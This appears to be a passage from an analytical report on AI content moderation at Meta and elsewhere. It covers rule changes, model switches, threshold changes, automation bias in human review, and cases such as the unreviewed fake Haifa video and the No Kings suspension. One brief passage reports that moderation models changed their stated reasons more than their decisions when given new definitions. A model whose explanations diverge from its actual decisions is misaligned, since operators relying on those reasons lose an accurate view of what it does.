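When a platform changes a rule, a trained classifier keeps applying the old one until someone retrains it. Suppose a platform relaxes its policy so that 30% of what used to count as disinformation is now allowed. If the classifier from the table goes on flagging the same posts, its precision immediately falls from 90% to 63%. The end of an election causes almost the same fall, so the operator couldn't tell from precision alone which problem to fix.

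Writing the policy into a language model's prompt should remove the delay, but the model may not fully follow the new wording. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested eight systems built on language models, along with Google's older Perspective API, on posts containing three slurs. Some posts used the slurs as insults, and in others members of the targeted groups had reclaimed them. Only the systems that took their policy from the prompt could be steered, and adding explicit definitions changed their stated reasons more than their decisions. An operator who checked a rule change by reading those reasons could wrongly conclude that it had taken effect.

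Training for one set of rules can also make a model worse at following another. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a Meta model for screening users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. On randomly chosen Bluesky posts, it had an F1 score of 0.14 out of 1 under the rules it was trained on. Its score rose to 0.24 when the researchers put Bluesky's policy in the prompt, but the general-purpose model Meta built it from scored 0.44 with the same policy. They did not test what happens when a platform revises its policy while the system is running.

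*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a different solution, in which the system stores labeled past cases. Each case that is similar enough to a new post counts as one vote on how to label it. When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases instead of retraining the model, which makes the change easy to trace. But staff have to find every affected case, because any they miss will still count as a vote based on the old rule. Matching banks have the same weakness when they contain entries made under an old policy.

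### The same rules, a different model

Replacing the model that applies an operator's rules can also change the decisions users get, even if the rules stay the same. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and user support but recently told staff to switch to its own new model, Muse Spark. Meta wrote in March that its move to AI enforcement wasn't changing its rules, only "the way we enforce these policies".

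#### Chance differences between equally good models

Two models can disagree even if they come from the same company. For *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez, Machado and colleagues trained a toxic-text classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the model's final layer and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a widely used published model.

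At least two of the 35 versions gave conflicting verdicts on 34% of the test statements. On average, two versions disagreed on 8.3% of the statements. The smaller figure better indicates what might happen if a platform retrained its model once, because the chance of finding at least one conflict grows with the number of versions compared. Conflicts affected about 35% of anti-LGBTQ statements, compared with about 30% of statements hostile to women or men.

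These percentages probably overstate the problem for ordinary posts. Several of the test collections were built to be difficult, and the published model was right only 58% to 68% of the time on three of the four. The models are also small and old by current standards. But some of the conflicts involved statements that human annotators had all agreed on, so the difficulty of the material doesn't explain all of the conflicts.

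Equally accurate models can make different decisions about the same post. Nobody can detect this arbitrariness by examining the model a platform uses without comparing it to others. A user whose post was removed can't know that another equally accurate model would have left it up, and so can't raise this in an appeal.

#### Consistent differences between companies' models

Models from different companies also disagree in systematic ways. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems for detecting hate speech, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Perspective. The comparison used 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups, according to TUN's *Divergence in AI Models’ Hate Speech Detection Revealed in New Study*. The researchers' own department, the Annenberg School for Communication, reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of Mistral's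 systems treated slurs as harmful even in sentences with a positive message, while other systems seemed to give more weight to the overall sentiment.

A platform that switched between two such systems would in effect change its rule on slurs without changing its written policy. Some platforms must switch because Google is retiring Perspective. The study can't show what Meta's switch did, because it tested language models that are now well behind the current ones and didn't include Gemini or Muse Spark.

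Newer models still differ when they receive identical instructions. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 the same full version of Bluesky's policy and 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Gemini had a precision of 55% and a recall of 67%, compared with 31% and 58% for GPT-5.6. By these figures, GPT-5.6 flagged about 50% more posts than Gemini and made more than twice as many false flags, while catching fewer violations. The sample contained fewer than 30 violations, so the difference in recall amounts to two or three posts and is less convincing than the difference in false flags.

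However, both models had an F1 score of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled as violations. An operator that compared its old and new models only on past violations could therefore miss a difference that users would quickly notice.

#### How much does the wording matter?

Spotify's researchers found that two equally accurate versions of a prompt could lead to different verdicts on individual texts, and *Case as Judge* gives a similar warning. Majumdar and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They gave models instructions ranging from a short list of labels to the full policy, and 95% to 96% of each model's verdicts stayed the same.

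Most posts are innocent under any version of the prompt, so most verdicts stay the same even when many flags change. On the random posts, adding detailed rules roughly halved the share that models flagged. For example, if a model flagged 80 posts out of 1,000 with a short prompt and only 40 of those 80 with a long one, 96% of its verdicts would be unchanged, but half of the flags would be gone. The share of flags that change is therefore a more useful measure than the share of all verdicts that change.

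Meta's checks before and after launch should stop a model that is clearly worse overall. To find out who gains or loses from a switch, Meta would also have to run the old and new models on the same live posts and have people review the posts on which they disagree. One insider told the Financial Times there wasn't enough oversight for such a fast rollout.

None of these experiments tested disinformation. It is often harder to judge from the post alone, so models may well disagree about it at least as often.

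### Does covering a language mean deciding well in it?

Meta says that its new systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the previous ones covered around 80 languages. That could be a big improvement for people whose languages had no automated moderation. But the figure doesn't measure how accurate the decisions are in each language. A system with an error rate of 5% in the languages that make up 95% of posts and 30% in all the others would still have an average error rate of only about 6%.

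Software can also handle some dialects of a covered language badly. In 2023, Meta's tools had trouble understanding Palestinian Arabic and in some cases lacked enough Hebrew data to work effectively, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023). *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), by the digital-rights group EFF, cites research by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found persistent inequities in the moderation of four "low-resource" languages, which have little training data.

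Those problems could partly reflect older technology, but language models have their own. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added explicit and implicit signs of the speaker's ethnicity to text and asked language models whether it was hateful. Some verdicts flipped, at rates that varied by ethnicity. Larger models were more robust, which partly supports Meta's expectation that more advanced systems will make fewer such mistakes.

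Gaps in accuracy between languages can widen after launch. Slang changes in every language, but a platform has fewer reviewers and fewer fresh examples in a small language, so it will probably take longer to notice that a model has fallen behind. Meta says its new systems understand rapidly changing slang and regional code words, but its employees have complained about missed nuance. Precision and recall for each language would be much better evidence than Meta's claim or the complaints.

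### When decisions become training data

Operators can train new models on their pipelines' past decisions. If the records still list a wrongful removal as a violation, the next model will learn from it as though it were correct.

Suppose, for illustration, that every new model makes 1,000 wrongful removals a day of its own and also repeats half of those made by the model before it. The first model makes 1,000, the second 1,500 and the third 1,750, and the number gradually levels off at 2,000. In general, if each model adds e errors and repeats a share a of the previous model's, the total approaches

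e / (1 − a).

If each model repeated 90% of the earlier errors, the total would level off near 10,000. That level depends heavily on how many errors people correct before the next round of training.

Missed fakes are harder to correct. If nobody reviews a fake that the system left up, the records may list it as an innocent post or omit it. New models then train on many familiar fakes but few of the kinds that earlier models missed.

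Direct evidence of such a loop on a real platform is scarce. The closest experiment here is by Majumdar and colleagues, who put past moderation decisions into the prompt as examples, without retraining any model. When they gave Google's Gemma 4 ten typical examples of each kind of violation in place of the written policy, its recall on random posts rose from 67% to 92%, but its precision fell from 42% to 31%. When they instead chose the examples that most resembled the post under review, models flagged too many posts and did much worse, particularly by labeling harmless posts as rude.

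A post surrounded by similar posts that a platform has already flagged may well look like a violation. But the prompts included only ten safe posts in total, which probably also pushed the models towards flagging. The experiment covered a single step, so it can't show whether errors would build up over several generations of models.

This problem may become more important as platforms replace reviewers. Meta reportedly trained its models on human decisions, but language models have since taken over about half of its review requests. Unless Meta pays people to keep labelling new posts, it will eventually have to train on old human decisions or on the output of earlier models.

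### When someone moves the threshold

The best-documented change to a threshold concerns hateful comments, not disinformation. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram, and Meta's managers made its automatic filters stricter. A Meta manager said the comments kept coming, especially from the Palestinian territories, so the company tightened the filters again for those territories alone.

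In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that December, US senator Elizabeth Warren repeated the thresholds reported by the Wall Street Journal. Meta normally hid a comment as hateful when its system was 80% certain it broke the rules. It lowered this threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. By the action rule, a threshold of 80% makes sense if hiding an innocent comment is four times as bad as missing a hateful one, while 25% makes sense if missing a hateful comment is three times as bad as hiding an innocent one.

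A Meta spokesperson gave the Journal a different reason, saying that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke the rules, according to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. This could justify a lower threshold if the system's scores had been calibrated when violations were rarer. Suppose the share of hateful comments rises from 2% to 10%, while hateful and innocent comments each look much as they did before. A comment that the unchanged model scores at 0.25 would now have about a 64% chance of being hateful, rather than 25%. But this reasoning holds only if the scores are informative in the local dialect, and Meta's tools had trouble with Palestinian Arabic. Lowering the threshold for people whose language the software classifies poorly is likely to hide many innocent comments.

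The Oversight Board partly confirms this. Meta told the Board that it had temporarily lowered its thresholds for automatically removing graphic content, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. Meta's statement was about removals, so the evidence for the 40% and 25% thresholds for hiding comments is still the Journal's reporting.

#### Was this drift?

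Meta lowered the thresholds on purpose, so the change was not drift. It put safety first and removed more content than it would have under the old thresholds. It also tried to limit the harm to users by withholding strikes, penalties that can lead to suspension, when a matching bank removed a video automatically.

Meta meant the October change to be temporary, but the Oversight Board found that the company had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December 2023. The war was still going on, so Meta may have decided to keep the emergency thresholds. If nobody had made that decision, the system's decisions would have drifted from what Meta intended, even though the system was behaving exactly as it had in October. EFF had warned in 2020 that measures adopted in a crisis often outlast it.

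### Why can outsiders rarely tell drift from policy?

Drift occurs when a system's decisions move away from what its designers intended, whereas in a deliberate policy change the decisions follow a new intention. Users can't tell the two apart, because they see only that posts they expected to stay up are gone, or that posts they expected to be removed are still up.

A Meta user whose comment vanished in October 2023 could not have known which of several plausible causes, if any, was responsible. Meta had deliberately lowered thresholds, its tools were weak in the local dialect, and some of its teams disagreed about how to apply the rules and to whom. Instagram's translation feature also had a fault that turned "Palestinian", next to an emoji and an innocuous Arabic phrase, into "Palestinian terrorists".

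Collecting more cases doesn't solve this problem. Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from more than 60 countries and found them consistent with years of reports that Meta censors content supporting Palestinians, but cautioned that the cases were not necessarily representative. The cases are good evidence that many people lost posts or reach, but much weaker evidence of why, because a lowered threshold and a misread dialect could each produce the same complaint.

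Researchers could post the same test items every month and record which ones the platform removes. A sudden change in the results would show that something in the pipeline had changed, but not whether anyone had intended it. To find out, they would need internal records of the thresholds, prompts and model versions in use on each date. The public learned about the comment thresholds and the move to Muse Spark from newspapers with sources inside Meta. It learned about the removal thresholds because the Oversight Board was reviewing two cases from the war.

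A platform could publish a dated log of these changes without giving adversaries much help. An entry could record that the company lowered a hate-speech threshold in one region, why it did so, and when it would review the decision, without revealing the threshold itself. If removals rose in a region with no matching entry, researchers would have good reason to suspect drift.

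## Do human reviewers notice when the machine is wrong?

In experiments, human reviewers catch some of the machine's mistakes, miss many others, and overturn some decisions that were right. This matters because platforms often cite human review as a safeguard against faulty models, and it works only if reviewers can tell the machine's mistakes from its correct decisions.

One reason reviewers miss the machine's errors is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence should make them doubt it. A reviewer might approve a wrongful removal because the system recommended it, or overlook a fake because the system didn't flag it. Displaying a score can make this worse through anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates too close to the first number they see. A reviewer who sees "92% likely misinformation" may be inclined to agree before reading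 the post.

### When the AI gives a wrong answer

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. Each worker saw one of five kinds of help, some of it from GPT-3.5, a now very old OpenAI model. The table shows how often workers were right when GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation reached the correct verdict and when it didn't.

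| What workers saw | AI verdict correct | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The AI's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| AI arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the AI's explanation was wrong, workers who read it were less accurate than workers with no help, and less accurate than a coin toss. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on correct ones, which suggests that they rarely noticed a problem. The explanations still raised overall accuracy from 59% to 74%, because the AI was right 78% of the time. But workers who accepted every AI verdict would have been right about as often as the AI, so the workers' own judgement seems to have made the results slightly worse.

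People did better in a newer experiment. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that workers could open on the same screen. Workers could use the verdict or ask for more research. They used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

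The certainty score also affected workers' choices. They used 63% of verdicts scored above 50% and 47% of those scored lower. The experiment varied certainty separately from correctness, so a high score did not make a verdict more likely to be right. The difference is consistent with anchoring, but also with workers reasonably assuming that the score reflected accuracy.

Neither experiment closely resembles a moderation queue. The workers had no policy to apply and no backlog, and Warren and colleagues allowed up to five minutes per claim. They also chose claims so that the AI would often be wrong, which may have made workers more alert than they would be with a system that was usually right.

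### Would professionals do better?

Studies that test crowdworkers may exaggerate automation bias, because crowdworkers have little reason to work carefully. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four had tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Among the other nine, the studies that had also done this found much weaker evidence of the bias.

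Even experts can miss errors in AI-written text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

Professional moderators know the rules better than crowdworkers, which should help them, but they also work much faster than the people in these experiments. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in moderation, cites earlier research showing that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement. None of these studies tested professional moderators on machine decisions about disinformation, so they don't provide a realistic error rate.

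### Why are rare mistakes harder to catch?

People who search for something rare often miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people looked for a target in a series of images. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

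According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. They also look at fewer objects and take less time before deciding that nothing is there. These changes reduce both correct detections and false alarms.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, researchers slipped known cases into the normal work of a 14-radiologist breast cancer screening practice. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers there than in a laboratory session where cancers were common.

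The machine's mistakes may be the rare targets a reviewer has to find. If reviewers followed the laboratory pattern exactly and 100 of 1,000 decisions were wrong, they would miss 16 of the mistakes. If a better model made only ten mistakes, they would miss three. Users would still be better off with the better model, but reviewers would catch 70% of its mistakes instead of 84%. An operator who had tested reviewers on a batch full of errors would therefore overestimate the share of errors they would catch in normal work.

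With a poor classifier, the rare item that reviewers need to spot may instead be real disinformation. In the earlier example, where only 8% of flags were right, a reviewer would clear about eleven innocent posts for each real violation and could easily clear the violation too.

Laboratory figures on the low-prevalence effect can't predict how well reviewers will catch the machine's errors, because spotting a wrongful removal is not much like spotting a tumour on a scan. Reviewers may recognise satire at once even if they rarely see it, but studying a false report more closely won't help them if the evidence they need is elsewhere. The effect is still a good reason to test reviewers at realistic error rates.

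### How much does a review correct?

A reviewer can also make new mistakes. Suppose a system removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and reverses 40 of the wrongful removals, but also reverses 27 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 60 wrongful removals and puts 27 violations back online, for a total of 87 errors. An operator could truthfully report that review had corrected 40 mistakes, although the number of errors fell by only 13.

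Let e be the share of removals that are wrong, h the share of those that the reviewer reverses, and f the share of correct removals that the reviewer also reverses. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f,

which rearranges to

e > f / (h + f).

Here h is 0.40 and f is 0.03, so review helps only if more than about 7% of removals are wrong. The table shows what the same reviewer would do with other systems.

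| Wrongful removals per 1,000 | Reversed rightly | Reversed wrongly | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120 | 21 | 201 |
| 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| 70 | 28 | 28 | 70 |
| 20 | 8 | 29 | 41 |

With the most accurate system, the reviewer doubles the number of errors. In practice, the increase might be smaller, because the low-prevalence effect would probably make a reviewer reverse fewer decisions, both correct and incorrect, as the system's mistakes became rarer.

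An error count also treats wrongful removals and misses as equally harmful. If a wrongful removal counts as 4 units of harm and a miss as 1, as in the earlier illustration, the harm in the original example falls from 400 to 267, a much larger improvement than the error count suggests. But if the posts concern a coup and a miss counts as 12, the harm rises from 400 to 564, because the 27 wrongly restored posts do more damage than the 40 corrected removals prevent. The same reviewer could therefore reduce total harm when checking posts about ordinary rumours but increase it in an emergency.

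### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

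When people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two usually worked better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made its performance worse.

In one experiment, an AI alone was right 73% of the time at recognising fake hotel reviews, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Detecting disinformation is much more like recognising fake reviews than classifying birds, so these results are not encouraging for moderation.

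Most of those experiments predate current language models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers. Even with more capable AI, people working with AI again did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.35).

The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Si and colleagues' experiment shows how explanations can raise average performance and still mislead people when the AI is wrong.

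Results varied widely across the studies behind these averages. Only 171 of the update's 1,955 measurements allowed a comparison with AI working alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the update, and its human authors checked only small samples of the agents' work.

### Can people recognise AI-made media?

When a reviewer disagrees with a detector about a picture, the reviewer may have little basis for judging which is right. Elmas cites an online game in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements of images and were right only 62% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

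Groups may do better than individuals. On r/RealOrAI, the Reddit community that Elmas studied, some members post pictures or videos whose origin they already know and challenge the others to judge whether they are real or AI-generated. A bot summarises the community's view after 12 hours. The community judged 72% of 285 such posts correctly, while individual comments that gave reasons were right 66% of the time. The gap between the community's results and the game's is harder to interpret, because the two used different material and the community's members had chosen to practise.

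Simply counting votes does not explain the community's advantage. When Elmas took the majority verdict of the reasoned comments on each post, accuracy was only 64%. Accuracy was 85% on posts with at least four such comments, though there were only 27 of them, and 45% on the 20 posts with exactly three.

The advantage may come from the few people who look for the source. Only 3.9% of the reasoned comments cited a search or an archive, while 70.5% pointed to something visible, such as strange hands or lighting. Evidence about the source appeared in 20.6% of the bot's summaries, perhaps because one good link can settle an argument. But most of those summaries concerned posts whose submitters did not know the answer, and the forum bans giving away the answer to a challenge. Elmas therefore can't show that finding the source caused the higher accuracy.

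More practice did not clearly help either. Over time, the community grew more suspicious of genuine posts and also appeared to catch more AI-made ones, but its overall accuracy did not change significantly. Someone working alone for a minute is more like a player of the game than like a community that has 12 hours. A reverse image search would probably help that person more than training to spot odd fingers.

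### Which review designs help?

#### Judging before seeing the machine's verdict

If reviewers record their own judgement first, the machine's answer can't influence it. Warren and colleagues describe this as a form of "cognitive forcing" but did not test it. Si and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, whose title states that cognitive forcing "can reduce overreliance" on AI. The general idea therefore has some experimental support, but neither fact-checking experiment shows whether it would work in a moderation queue.

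This design also gives the platform a record of two independent judgements whenever the reviewer and the machine disagree, which it can send to someone more senior. But the reviewer loses the time that the machine's answer would have saved.

#### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

Showing reviewers the evidence has more direct support. In Si and colleagues' experiment, workers who saw only Wikipedia passages were right 54% of the time on claims that the AI got wrong, compared with 35% for those who saw only the AI's explanation. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 73% and 74%. Workers who saw both the passages and the explanation did not do significantly better than those who saw the passages alone.

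Reading the passages took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the explanation. A reviewer who read the passages could check about 190 items in an eight-hour shift, less than half the 420 assumed earlier.

Showing workers the AI's arguments for both sides also reduced over-reliance, but it made them less accurate when the ordinary explanation would have been correct. Since the AI was right 78% of the time, switching to two-sided arguments would gain roughly five correct judgements per 100 claims and lose about 11.

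Where the evidence appears may also affect whether people open it. Almost two-thirds of Warren and colleagues' participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies that used links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked them. Every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much it improved their decisions. Providing evidence would also help less with breaking news, when reliable evidence may not exist yet.

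#### Planting known errors in the queue

A good way for a platform to measure reviewers' performance is to secretly add cases with known answers to their queues. When this was tried with radiologists, none reported noticing the inserted cases. It's less clear that the practice makes people more accurate.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. Only one attempt, adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn".

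More false alarms could cancel the benefit. If planted errors raised the illustrative reviewer's rate of correct reversals from 40% to 60%, but also raised the rate of wrong reversals from 3% to 6%, there would be 94 errors after review instead of 87. The platform would need to measure both rates before deciding that the method worked.

#### Choosing where to trust the machine

People can also decide in advance which kinds of cases to leave to the model. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, had 240 crowdworkers write keyword rules for a model that detected toxic comments. The model could act only on comments that contained a chosen word and that it judged toxic. The experiment compared this arrangement with the model acting alone and with keyword rules used without a model.

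The combined method had higher precision than the model alone, both on Wikipedia comments like those in the training data and on unfamiliar comments from Reddit. It also beat the keyword rules on the Wikipedia comments, but not on Reddit, where the model was much weaker.

Of the four designs, only this one has support from a controlled moderation experiment. But precision can rise because the system acts on fewer comments, and the study did not measure how many toxic comments it missed overall. Disinformation also rarely contains telltale words. A platform might instead use the model for copies of stories that fact-checkers have already examined, and send new claims to human reviewers.

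The moderation system *Venire* (2024) uses a model to predict which cases moderators will disagree about, then sends those cases to a panel. In a think-aloud study, moderators who tried it on real cases resolved difficult ones more confidently, but the study did not measure whether the panel's decisions were more accurate.

### Can human oversight protect a bad system?

Many policies respond to an unreliable algorithm by requiring a person to check its decisions. In a passage quoted by *Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024), Ben Green points to automation bias and warns that such policies can end up "legitimizing the use of faulty and controversial algorithms" without fixing their underlying problems. The same paper notes that the manual for COMPAS, a tool used to predict whether offenders will commit another crime, tells staff to override its scores when appropriate. This instruction makes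 staff responsible for catching the tool's mistakes but isn't evidence that they can catch them.

A platform might defend a moderation classifier that handles a dialect badly by saying that people review its removals. If those reviewers reversed only 40% of the wrongful removals, most of the affected users would still lose their posts. The promise of review might also have persuaded a regulator to accept a classifier it would otherwise have rejected.

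The experiments support Green's premise that people often fail to catch a machine's mistakes, but they don't test whether oversight rules lead organisations to use worse systems. To find out, researchers would need to compare the systems organisations launch with and without such a rule.

Imperfect review can still be better than none. People in the experiments caught some errors, and the reviewer in the example restored 40 users' posts. If a platform would run the classifier anyway, removing the reviewer would leave those users worse off. A reviewer can also notice that a rule makes no sense for a new event, while a model that followed the rule perfectly would keep applying it.

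This reply is much weaker if the platform is still deciding whether to launch the classifier, because the promise of human review could persuade it to go ahead. To reduce that risk, a regulator could require platforms to test reviewers on cases with known answers, with classifier errors about as common as in real use, and to publish how many wrong decisions and how many correct ones the reviewers reverse. A platform whose reviewers did badly could not then use them to justify a faulty classifier.

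## Why do some wrong decisions never reach a person in time?

Even a perfect reviewer can correct only the decisions they see. Some wrong decisions sit in a queue that nobody gets to, and others reach a person only after the harm is done. This happened in two cases on Meta's platforms, one in which a fake war video stayed up and another in which a genuine protest group lost its account.

### A fake war video that nobody reviewed

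On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a user in the Philippines posted a video of ruined buildings and smoke, labelled as live footage of Haifa. The user posted it on a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source and had 161,000 followers. The video drew more than 700,000 views. The Oversight Board ruled on the case in March 2026 and traced how Meta had handled the post.

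On the day the post appeared, Meta's misinformation classifier put it in the queue for outside fact-checkers. None of them ever reviewed it, because Meta flags more posts than they can handle.

AFP's fact-checkers had already found a very similar TikTok video to be false and AI-generated. Meta can extend a fact-checker's rating to other posts, but only if they are identical or nearly identical, and the Board thought the text added to this version may have been enough to prevent a match. Broader matching can save fact-checkers a lot of work. Suppose they can rate 50 posts a day and the queue holds 1,000, made up of 100 videos in ten versions each. A day's ratings deal with 50 posts if each rating covers one version, and 500 if each covers all ten. Like any matching, this risks also catching posts that debunk the video.

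Six users reported the post a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems did not prioritise it for human review. The reports may not have said that the video was fake. One of those users later appealed to the Board, complaining about "terrorism acts" but giving no clear sign of knowing that AI had made the video. Several commenters had said the video was AI-generated, but no one at Meta acted on their comments.

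The war should have made all this less likely. Meta had activated its Crisis Policy Protocol, a set of emergency measures, for both countries and declared the conflict a "Trending Event" to help fact-checkers find viral falsehoods. But the automated systems still judged the post with their usual models and thresholds. In October 2023 Meta had lowered its thresholds, which probably caught many innocent posts. Doing so here would not have helped, because the classifier had already flagged the video, and more flags would have lengthened a queue that was too long. The system needed a way to move a widely viewed post about a current war to the front of the queue.

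Even if an ordinary reviewer had opened the post, they could not have applied the "High Risk AI" label that the Board thought it deserved. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can attach that label, and nobody escalated the post to them. Meta also relied on outside organisations, which it calls Trusted Partners, to warn it about dangerous falsehoods, but it told the Board that none had flagged this video or any related trend. The Board called this unacceptable, since many partners were complaining that Meta had become less responsive, partly because of cuts to its own teams.

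The policy teams first looked at the video after the Board had taken the case. Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) gives the date as 18 November, 156 days after the post went up. The teams decided that too much time had passed for a label to be relevant or urgent. This is partly reasonable, because few people were still likely to see a five-month-old post about a war that had ended. But it also lets a platform that is slow to review posts use the delay as a reason to leave them uncorrected. The Board found several other versions of the video, all unlabelled, circulating on Meta's platforms weeks after the original.

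The Board then asked about the people behind the page. Meta investigated and found that the page's administrators had broken rules against faking engagement and misrepresenting identity. It disabled three accounts, which also took down the page and the video. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, a Meta programme that pays creators. Meta could therefore have acted on the administrators' behaviour without deciding whether the video was false, but it did not investigate them until the Board asked.

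The Board agreed with Meta that the video did not have to come down, because it was unlikely to cause imminent violence. A timely review could still have led to a "High Risk AI" label, which would have warned viewers, and a pop-up, which might have put some people off resharing the post. Meta would not have demoted the post because of the label, but it probably would have done so if a fact-checker had rated it "false". The unread queue was therefore the failure that mattered most for limiting the spread, while the lack of any escalation mattered most for telling viewers the truth.

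The Oversight Board ruled almost nine months after the war. By then the United States and Israel had begun new strikes on Iran, and viral AI-made falsehoods were rising sharply again, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs new rules for AI-generated content*.

### A protest account that looked like a bot

Meta's systems made the opposite mistake on 17 October 2026. The No Kings Coalition, a group opposed to President Trump, was holding nearly 3,000 events across the United States to encourage early voting in the midterm elections on 3 November. Instagram took the group's account offline at around 1:30 p.m. Eastern time.

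Followers could see the account again after about 90 minutes, but its organisers could not use it for about four hours. They regained full access at 5:33 p.m., according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*. Anyone who checked only whether the page was visible would have thought the problem was over by mid-afternoon.

Just after 6 p.m., Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that accounts that post, share or comment very often can trigger automated systems, and that this had happened to No Kings in error. The group replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours, along with livestreams to thousands of viewers, and that Meta's excuse "doesn't add up".

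The next day Stone said that engineers had traced the problem mainly to the reading activity of a tool based on Anthropic's Claude. Meta's network security systems had detected the tool going through profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the normal rate, which resembled bot activity. About an hour after the suspension, an automated re-review identified the error and restored the account, but fixing the administrators' access took longer.

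The New Republic's *Meta Defends Blocking No Kings’ Instagram in the Middle of Event* presents the group's objection as an answer to this second explanation, but the objection fits the first much better. A group that had hardly posted could still have had a tool reading thousands of pages, so the second explanation could be true even though the first was wrong. Meta did not say which tool it was, who was running it, or how it was connected to the account. IBTimes UK's *Meta Blames Claude AI for No Kings Instagram Ban* points out that naming the tool does not establish that the organisers generated the traffic or that Anthropic interfered with the protests.

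The coalition also said it had received reports that posts about No Kings and early voting were hard to find across Meta's platforms, which Stone's explanation did not address. Senator Chris Murphy called for an investigation. Popular Information, an outlet critical of Meta, asked the company whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings. Meta did not answer and pointed to Stone's second statement. None of this shows that anyone ordered the suspension, but outsiders could not check either of Meta's explanations and had to take its word for the second just after it had withdrawn the first.

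This was a bot-detection error. By Meta's account, the system reacted to the speed and volume of requests, and nobody had judged whether anything the group posted was false.

The case still matters for disinformation because platforms find covert campaigns partly by looking for accounts that behave like machines. That signal is most likely to mislead on days like 17 October, when a real political group is unusually busy. It is also becoming less informative. A few years ago, automated reading at high speed was fairly good evidence of a scraper or a fake account. Now an ordinary campaign worker might ask an AI tool to read every post under a hashtag, and the account would look automated even though the people behind it were who they claimed to be.

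Instagram made the mistake much worse by taking the account offline, a severe response to a signal that gave no information about what the group had published. If the concern was that a program was reading too fast, Instagram could have slowed its requests or asked someone to log in again. Either would have hindered a scraper with very little effect on a genuine group.

#### When one machine checks another

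An automated check found the mistake in about an hour, far sooner than any person looked at the Haifa video, so automated re-review can be useful. But one success with a famous account doesn't show how often it works, and Meta did not say how many suspensions such checks reverse.

A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose software wrongly suspends 1,000 accounts, and a second model recognises 90% of such errors. It would restore 900 accounts. But if 600 came from a blind spot that both models share, the second would restore only 90% of the other 400, or 360. The remaining 640 users would be told that Meta had reviewed their case and upheld the decision.

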